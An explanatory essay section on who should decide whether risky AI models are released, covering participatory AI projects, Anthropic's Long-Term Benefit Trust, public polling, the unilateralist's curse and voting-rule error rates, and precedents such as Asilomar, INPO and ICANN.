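Future people can't say what they want or dismiss a representative who serves them badly. Some governments have appointed someone to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. But a commissioner for AI might not know which way to vote, because in Jones's model, caring more about the future could either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. A seat for future people would mostly add its holder's opinion, though the holder could at least make other members explain how they had taken later generations into account.

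### BigScience

The people who built the multilingual model BLOOM had unusually direct power over it. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes BigScience, the project behind the model, as a year-long workshop with over 1,000 participants from 60 countries. Working groups dealt with the model's design, training data, languages and testing.

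Participants also influenced the project's principles. Those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia were among those who warned that fully open data could lead to exploitation. The data group's list of values came to include a community's right to share in the financial and social benefits of its language data. BLOOM's licence forbids several uses, including in immigration and asylum processes. That ban is close to a rule Nicholas and Bhatia wanted, but it is hard to enforce against people who have downloaded the weights.

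Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that the participants represented only a small part of the world's cultures, and that rules based only on their values could put their interests first. The choice of languages shows the problem. BigScience let any three participants fluent in another language add it if they helped choose the texts. It trained BLOOM on Basque, which has fewer than a million speakers, but not on Amharic, which has many more. The rule was a sensible way to avoid bad data, but it selected languages by who could contribute rather than by how many people the model would affect.

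BigScience could give its members this much control partly because it had no customers or investors to satisfy and could use a public supercomputer provided by France. A company would have to give up some of its own power to do the same.

### The EU code and the Partnership on AI

Participants had much less control over the code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. About 1,000 took part between September 2024 and July 2025, including developers, academics and civil society groups. They could attend meetings and comment on drafts, but 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, picked by the Commission's AI Office, wrote the text. The leading developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Act lets the AI Office invite developers and national authorities to "participate", while civil society and academics may "support the process".

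The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final code leaves it out of the four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other risks. The chairs may have thought that other laws dealt with discrimination better, so the change doesn't prove that companies got their way. But a company could refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, while civil society groups that disliked the result could only complain.

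The Partnership on AI shows that numbers alone don't give outsiders power. Large technology companies founded it in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and civil society. Non-profits came to outnumber companies among its members, but the Partnership could only publish research and recommendations. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and it saw a shrinking role for groups like itself. A vote inside the Partnership could not have produced that ban, because the Partnership had no authority over what companies built or sold.

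### What participants could change in 80 projects

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined how much power participatory AI projects usually give people. They searched computing and AI conferences for papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods, and found 80, in areas such as education, healthcare, public services and content moderation. They coded each project by why it involved people, what they could influence, who they were and how they took part. They also invited 23 of the papers' authors to interviews, and 12 agreed.

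| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model's features, aims or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants could reject the use of AI | 0 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
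| Community members took part throughout | 3 |

Some projects used stand-ins. Teachers played children, actors played patients, and company employees spoke for people of a similar background. Other teams trained a model to predict what participants would want, so they would not have to keep asking. In one such project, many participants' priorities had changed by the end, so a model of their first answers would have been out of date. The interviewees mostly blamed a lack of time and money, and one said that "participatory" often meant two hours. Some also described conflicts with their organisations' priorities.

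The zero in the table partly results from how Delgado and colleagues selected the papers. A community that talked researchers out of using AI would probably not appear in a collection of papers about building AI systems. The search also missed journals and policy institutes. Still, the selection can't easily explain most of the other figures, especially how few projects came back to the same people.

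### Grading the company consultations

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organisation's decision |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
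| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a specified event occurs |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

They place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment at level 1. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed some wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses to train a model that it released. The experiment could have reached level 2 if the company had set rules in advance for editing and accepting the principles. Landemore writes that the research model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. But she adds that a small internal team, with some outside advice, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

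Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts. Ovadya and colleagues put its rulings on individual posts at level 4 because those rulings bind Meta, but put its advice on general policy at only level 1. They add that Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative. A high level therefore means that a company has given up power, though not necessarily to the public. They assess representation separately, along with whether members are well informed and whether the organisation can legally bind itself.

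On the same scale, the drafting of the EU code was at level 1, because the chairs could decide what to do with each comment. Meta's Community Forums on AI were also at level 1. OpenAI's programme of democratic inputs funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023, but Landemore, who advised it, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. These exercises mostly dealt with how an AI model or platform should behave. In a level 4 process for releases, a developer would have to convene an assembly before releasing any model above a set capability and follow the assembly's decision. No leading developer is known to have promised this.

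Citizens' assemblies outside AI have had more influence when a binding decision followed them. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen at random recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered, but the government dropped or weakened many of them.

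### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power than any of the AI companies' consultations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' company has 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance investors' financial interests against its mission and the interests of "those materially affected" by its conduct.

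Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four serving in October: Stubbs, the heads of a global health organisation and a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The Trust is therefore an expert body. Its members may care a great deal about the people affected, including those who speak Amharic or will live in the next century, but those people cannot choose or replace them.

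The trustees are partly independent. They hold no stake in Anthropic, so they would lose no money directly if a delay lowered its share price. But Kahn reports that a fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he favoured Anthropic as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic's management. A ban on joining the company for a few years after leaving the Trust would reduce that incentive.

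Outsiders also can't check the Trust's rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), notes that the trust agreement is not public. When the post appeared in early October, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty, so the Trust's directors held only half the filled seats and the chief executive could break a tie.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. For example, the Trust can veto some of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is a real check on management. But the public could not overrule the trustees if they accepted a risk that most people would reject.

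### Whom the public trusts

Recent surveys show that Americans distrust AI companies, but the results are less consistent on who should decide instead. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

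*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC on 24–28 September. When asked which party they trusted to handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

Scientific and international bodies are more popular. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults who should decide how advanced AI is developed. Their top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and AI companies came fourth. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found something similar in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, which surveyed 2,000 adults about whom they trusted to govern advanced AI. Respondents preferred multinational bodies and partnerships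 between government and business, even though they thought American dominance in AI was very important.

These answers support independent oversight more clearly than they support giving the public a vote. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, another American survey, independent experts and non-profits were the most trusted to ensure safeguards, while community input in AI decisions ranked well below trust and accountability as a priority. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that voters of both parties wanted the American public to decide AI's future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll surveyed 1,502 registered voters in September for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. Few people would choose billionaires over the public, and the same voters ranked AI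 last among 13 issues.

Americans are also a small share of the people at risk. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), respondents in countries including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly. An international body led by the United States might therefore satisfy many Americans without gaining much trust in those countries.

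### Consultation after the decision

Critics of participation argue that it can make a decision look legitimate when the company has already made it. In 1969, the American urban planner Sherry Arnstein described this problem with a ladder of eight rungs, from officials manipulating citizens at the bottom to citizens taking charge at the top. She placed consultation in between and counted it as tokenism. *To be truly participative* applies her ladder to AI and warns that "we consulted the community" can be used to justify releasing a system the community has no further control over.

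Delgado and colleagues disagree with an interviewee who thought that two hours of participation was better than none. They say it can be worse if it uses up people's time for someone else's benefit or takes the place of a process with real power. Access Now faced this problem in the Partnership on AI. Staying would have lent its reputation to a body that it thought changed little, but by leaving it gave up its chance to argue with the companies.

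Binding powers and published reasons are the best answer to this objection. Suppose a developer asks an assembly whether to release a model, and 70% of the members want it to wait. At level 1, the developer can release the model and say that it listened. If it must publish the vote and its reasons for disagreeing, outsiders can judge those reasons. At level 2, it can overrule the assembly only on grounds it set out beforehand, such as an error of fact, and at level 3 it has to wait.

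These protections fail if the developer controls the question. The developer could ask which safeguards the model should have at release and promise to obey the answer, but never let the assembly choose a delay. A refusal would also cost the developer much more once it has trained a model and promised it to customers. An assembly would need to meet before those commitments, be able to say no, and include members whom the developer could not choose or dismiss. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that if the members are poorly informed or easy to manipulate, making their decision binding only locks in a mistake.

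A single vote would also become less useful as developers updated the model. *To be truly participative* describes an early experiment in Malawi, a voice-based system for reporting crises that its author is helping to build. Community councils are meant to oversee the system's data, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget there. A frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could pay for such councils much more easily, but would have to accept the delays they caused.

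## Whether a collective body would judge better than a company

A body that represented everyone at risk could still make worse decisions than the companies it overruled. The argument's fifth premise is that such a body would be better than a company at judging which risks are justified. It would have to let through fewer dangerous models without blocking too many useful ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

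Suppose five developers each have a similar model that is too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each can release its model without the others' agreement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If release required a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is 0.9%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas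 of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even among people who all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues model such a group, in which each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action does harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors, one person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people who can each act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and it rises as more people gain the ability to act. The problem is worst when nobody can undo the action, as with publishing a model's weights.

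A collective body could therefore improve on the companies even if its members were no wiser or better motivated. But much of the improvement comes from having one decision instead of five, which almost any single decider would provide. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. A monopoly developer would also remove it, and would release the dangerous model 10% of the time. A collective body would lower that further, to 0.9%, by combining several judgements.

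Companies could also correct for the curse themselves by requiring a margin of safety. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. This works without communication, but only if everyone does it, and competition gives each company a reason not to.

One objection is that people who acted alone have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of America's war in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. They answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may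 have helped in the past because other pressures, such as deference to the Church, made people too timid. Competition puts the opposite pressure on AI companies, pushing them towards release, so it makes the curse worse.

### Majorities, vetoes and shared mistakes

A collective body can also be too cautious. If each of five members can veto a safe model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution alone.

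The next table gives the results for each voting rule, if members make both kinds of mistake 10% of the time.

| Votes needed for release, out of five | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one. If dangerous and safe models are equally common, requiring four of five votes to approve a release, instead of three, makes sense when releasing a dangerous model is more than 9 times as bad. Requiring all five instead of four makes sense only when it is more than 729 times as bad. Unanimity also becomes less practical as a body grows. In a group of 14, at least one member would wrongly object to a good proposal 77% of the time.

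These figures assume that members make mistakes independently, but members who all read the same test report may make the same mistake. Suppose a flawed test makes all five members judge 5% of dangerous models safe, and separate mistakes raise the share that each member misjudges to 10%. A majority would then release 5.1% of dangerous models.

| How much of each member's 10% error the others share | Release if any one can decide | Release by majority vote |
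|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half | 28% | 5.1% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Companies are less dangerous when they tend to misjudge the same models, but these shared errors also remove most of the benefit of voting. Adding members to the body doesn't help, because even a thousand members would still release the 5% of dangerous models that had fooled everyone.

Shared errors seem likely in AI, because few organisations can test frontier models and they use similar methods. A second team of testers would therefore improve a collective body's judgement more than a sixth member would. If each team independently missed 5% of dangerous models, only 0.25% would get past both.

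### Independence and capture

Members of a collective body need not profit from a release, whereas a company's executives usually do. But the companies may gain control of the body. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly voting to release a dangerous model, the chance of release under majority rule is 0.9%. If companies control two of the votes and always use them to favor release, that chance rises to 27%, because only one of the other three members has to make a mistake. Requiring four votes for release would keep it to 2.8%.

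Companies can also influence a collective body by writing the standards it applies. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying for the oil industry, and the government adopted many of them as regulations. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate in offshore oil and gas work was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. Weak standards were probably not the only reason, but the inherent danger of offshore work does not easily explain the difference.

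Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards authority, and AI companies could gain the same influence over it. The simplest protection is to keep the body that writes the standards separate from anyone who lobbies for the companies, as the commission recommended for the oil industry.

### More points of view, less knowledge

A body can hear from more people than a company does, but most of its members will know less about the model. Suppose a company is wrong 10% of the time and each member of a five-member body is wrong 25% of the time. A majority of the body would then be wrong about 10% of the time, the same as one company. If each member were wrong 30% of the time, the majority would be wrong 16% of the time, which is worse than one company but much better than the 41% error rate when any one of five companies can release.

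However, the less informed body would also block 16% of safe models, while five separate companies would almost never all hold back a safe one. Such a body could therefore do more harm by denying people useful models than by exposing them to dangerous ones. It would be a reasonable choice for preventing catastrophes but a poor one for approving products such as translation software.

A wider membership can also correct a bias among the developers. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the action was a bad idea never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier developers would similarly leave out everyone who stayed out of the field because they thought the work was too dangerous. Accuracy alone is therefore a reason to include outsiders, whether or not they deserve a seat.

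Discussion can help members of a collective body catch one another's mistakes, though a confident speaker may also persuade the rest to share an error. Discussion also takes time. If a body needs six months to study a model and developers release a better one every three months, they will have released two better models by the time the body reaches a verdict.

### One decision for everyone

A company that is too cautious does little damage, because its rivals can supply a similar product. If a collective body wrongly forbids a model, nobody can supply it, and the public may never learn what it missed. Rivals can't make up for a wrongly released model in the same way, because one release can be enough to cause a disaster. The power to bind every company is therefore most useful for preventing mistakes that can't be undone, and hardest to justify for mistakes that a company could quickly correct.

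Whoever has the power to stop dangerous AI could also use that power for other purposes. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, raised this among several objections to Anthropic's June proposal for a possible pause. The group argues that a pause would fail unless every government and computer company obeyed it. It also argues that rival states would not trust one another or open their systems to inspectors, and that nobody could enforce the pause against a large power. If a pause did work, the group says, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide.

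The group's experience with another proposed institution supports part of this argument. It had promoted a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what such an organisation should do, but that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it. Anthropic's promise to research verification could therefore solve the easier part of the problem.

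In June, another critic, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Three months later, Musk voiced support for pacing, and in November Anthropic delayed its own training. No joint slowdown has followed, so the critics may yet be right, but his prediction about Musk now looks less certain.

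The amount of surveillance a pause requires depends on what it forbids. A limit on only the largest training runs could require monitoring almost no one, at least until better training methods forced governments to lower the limit.

The Internet Governance Project is more persuasive about national security. Two days before Anthropic's proposal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models were powerful enough for the government's voluntary review. The group thinks Anthropic's warnings encourage officials to treat AI as a weapon against China. It notes that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to deny civilians strong encryption so that it could keep spying on their messages. A regulator with a secret threshold could likewise restrict a model for political reasons, and outsiders would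 struggle to prove it.

But this danger remains if companies make the decision. Officials used export controls against two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 without any collective body. A body that had to publish its reasons and include people outside the government might make that kind of power harder to abuse.

The group also doubts that AI improving itself will lead to an all-powerful system, and it points out that humanity has survived the three years since the first call for a pause. That survival is weak evidence against the warnings, which are mostly about models more capable than any that existed in that time.

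### DNA research after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a committee of leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments, and they did.

About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide what to do next. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how they voted to resume work under safeguards just before their deadline of noon on the last day. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Stanley Cohen, another opponent, said he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. If the meeting had needed unanimity, these few objectors could have blocked any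 agreement on safeguards.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, had just created a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The committee immediately adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, the guidelines bound only research that the NIH funded, though they also influenced private companies. They had no force abroad, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how a European scientific body left each country to choose between the American rules and Britain's.

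The rules stayed strict until the end of 1978. By 1982, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The committee may have prevented accidents, or it may have spent years guarding against a very small danger. Fredrickson thinks neither the lack of accidents nor the later medical benefits should count in judging Asilomar, because nobody there could have known about them. By that standard the scientists did well, because they stopped when they knew little, restarted within months under safeguards, and relaxed the rules as they learned more.

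The committee's later record is less impressive. In 1988, it split over the first American trial to put foreign genes into a person, and the director of the NIH insisted on a unanimous decision. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, one of the researchers recalls that he found this strange, because even his own group almost never agreed unanimously on contentious issues. The committee approved the trial that December by 13 votes to 0, with one abstention. Then the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued over the review process, and the researchers could not treat their first patient until May 1989, seven months after the director insisted on unanimity.

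According to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014), by 1997 the Food and Drug Administration had sole authority to approve gene therapy trials, and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could only advise. Two years later, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, and investigators found several failures of oversight. His death does not show that a stronger committee would have stopped the trial. The committee's reviews of individual trials ended in 2019 because they duplicated other checks. The NIH said that only 1% of trials had met the criteria for such a review since 2016. In *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, Hammond (2020) complains that hardly anyone outside American science noticed the end of a national review body.

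Like AI developers today, the biologists were competing for discoveries and were among the first to warn about their own work. Their restraint is evidence that rivals can stop for a while. But they had little money at stake, and most depended on public grants, which the government could withhold. The leading AI companies pay for their own research and would lose far more by stopping.

Asilomar also left out most of the people at risk. Almost everyone who voted was a scientist, and years of hostile hearings, town meetings and proposed laws followed. A wider meeting might have taken longer to decide but faced less opposition afterwards.

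### Inspectors from the nuclear industry

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Its inspectors visit every nuclear site in the country. When the Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO, teams of about 20 people, some on loan from other companies, inspected each site every two years. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including preparation and writing up.

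The institute grades each site from 1 to 5, and its president reads out the grades to all the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 must explain the problem on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. The industry's insurer also charges less for sites with good grades.

These methods worked at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where inspectors in the 1980s found serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. Their concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, to shut the plant. The institute then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Emergency shutdowns have become much less common across the industry since the 1980s. The commission gives the institute part of the credit, though the commission was inspecting the same plants and nobody can say how it would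 have done alone.

INPO is good evidence that an outside body can know as much as the companies it inspects. It matches industry salaries and had about 400 employees in 2010. Its $99 million budget came to less than $1 million per reactor, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

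However, INPO is not a multi-stakeholder body. Senior industry executives sit on its board, the companies pay for it, and the public never sees the grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial and criticised some inspections as too lenient.

Membership is also voluntary. Every American company with a nuclear plant belongs, but newer firms are less keen. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal trial of new reactors had joined the institute's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully because the government had not settled its own rules. A similar body for AI might work well for Google and Anthropic but have no influence over a start-up that had discovered a cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

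Frontier developers share one of the nuclear industry's reasons to cooperate, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on the nuclear industry's history to argue that voluntary bodies can help make AI safer. But the commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because their technology was more varied and changeable and they had more secrets to protect from one another. Both problems are worse for AI companies. If the cost of a leading model kept growing at its recent rate, it would rise about twelvefold between inspections two years apart.

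AI companies also lack a strong regulator to back up their inspectors. A bad grade from INPO matters to a nuclear plant partly because the government can close the plant and insurers can raise its premiums. An AI standards authority would have much less influence unless Congress gave officials the power to block a model.

### ICANN and internet addresses

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is the best-known multi-stakeholder body with real power. It coordinates the system that lets computers find a website from its name. That system depends on a central list, called the root zone, of approved endings such as .com and .org. Anyone who wants a new ending to work throughout the internet needs ICANN's approval.

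ICANN is a Californian non-profit that governs through private contracts. Businesses, engineers and internet users take part in its decisions, while governments only advise. The Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), a speech on ICANN's history, describes ICANN as "a mess for its first 12 years". In 2002, its president declared the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. The United States had planned to give up control in 2000 but kept it until 2016. The speaker still considers ICANN a success and thinks the known alternatives are worse.

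A collective body can also be extremely slow. Companies and communities could apply for new web address endings in 2012 and then not again until 2026, when the fee was $227,000, according to CircleID's *ICANN Opens New gTLD Applications for First Time Since 2012* (2026). CADE's *ICANN receives more than 1,600 applications in 2026 new gTLD round* (2026) reports that more than 1,600 applications had arrived by the August deadline. A 14-year wait for a medical model could do much more harm than one for a web address, because it could lead to many deaths.

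Sophia Bekele, whose company applied to run .africa, criticises ICANN's appeals process in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, writing that an appeal costs millions of dollars in legal fees and that even winners may get nothing. One applicant won its case and $235,000 in costs, but ICANN still refused it the domain endings it wanted. Another case lasted 11 years and ended only when someone noticed that the company behind it had dissolved in 2018. Bekele has her own grievance, and unhappy applicants are a poor sample of all ICANN's decisions. Still, these cases show why an appeals panel needs a deadline and the power to reverse a decision.

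Charles Mok, an internet policy scholar whom Bekele was criticising, replied that he did not regard ICANN as a model for AI. He thought ICANN treated civil society groups imperfectly but better than AI governance does, because it had included them from the beginning.

The greatest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the root zone, the central directory of internet domains that ICANN coordinates. A website whose owner defies ICANN may become impossible to find, so almost everyone has a reason to cooperate. An AI company can train and sell a model without relying on any such shared system. The Internet Governance Project speaker therefore found it "laughable" to imagine all the interests in AI agreeing on one institution.

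Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to the root zone, because so few companies can make them. But a website depends on the root zone every day, whereas an AI company can keep using the chips it already has without anyone's permission. Governments also control chip exports, so a multi-stakeholder body could use chips as leverage only if governments let it.

### Rules that would answer particular objections

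Some of these objections apply only to badly designed bodies. A body's founders could answer the objection about knowledge by giving its testers the same access to models as the developer's staff and paying them as well as the companies do. Anthropic has already offered outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Two teams could reduce shared mistakes by writing down their conclusions before seeing each other's.

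Deadlines would limit delay, but the rules also have to specify what happens if the body misses one. After 30 days, for example, a company might be allowed to begin a limited release that it could withdraw, but not to publish the model's weights. The 30 days should start only when the testers have the access they need. Otherwise, a company could withhold information until the deadline passed. In an emergency, the body could issue interim rules within days, as the DNA committee did, and write better ones later.

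The voting rule could depend on whether a company can reverse its decision. Three votes out of five might be enough for a release through the company's own app, while publishing weights might need four. No member should have a veto. The higher requirement would sometimes block weights that are safe to publish, but the company could try again with more evidence.

Blocks should also expire. A block might last 90 days unless members voted to renew it, preferably after hearing from testers who had not worked on the first decision. The body's powers could lapse after five years unless legislators renewed them. This would make it easier to close a body that had become abusive or unnecessary, but companies could also lobby to close a useful one. Legislators would need to decide in public, after reviewing the body's record.

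Both developers and people exposed to the risk should be able to appeal to a separate panel. If only developers could appeal, the collective body would be challenged only when it blocked a model, which would give it a reason to approve too many. The panel would need the power to overturn decisions and a deadline of perhaps a month for its rulings. An appeal should not automatically stop a reversible release while the panel considers it, since opponents could then delay any such release by filing appeals.

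A narrow remit would make the power to stop AI harder to abuse. ICANN's rules forbid it to regulate what people publish online. A body for AI could likewise have authority over only a short list of catastrophic dangers, and not over a model's political opinions. It would also have to publish its reasons and its members' votes, except for details that would help an attacker.

None of these rules would help much with a danger that nobody knows how to test for. The body's members would then probably make the same mistake as the companies. But the body could require every developer to begin with a small, reversible release, while a company that did this alone might lose customers to a rival that didn't.
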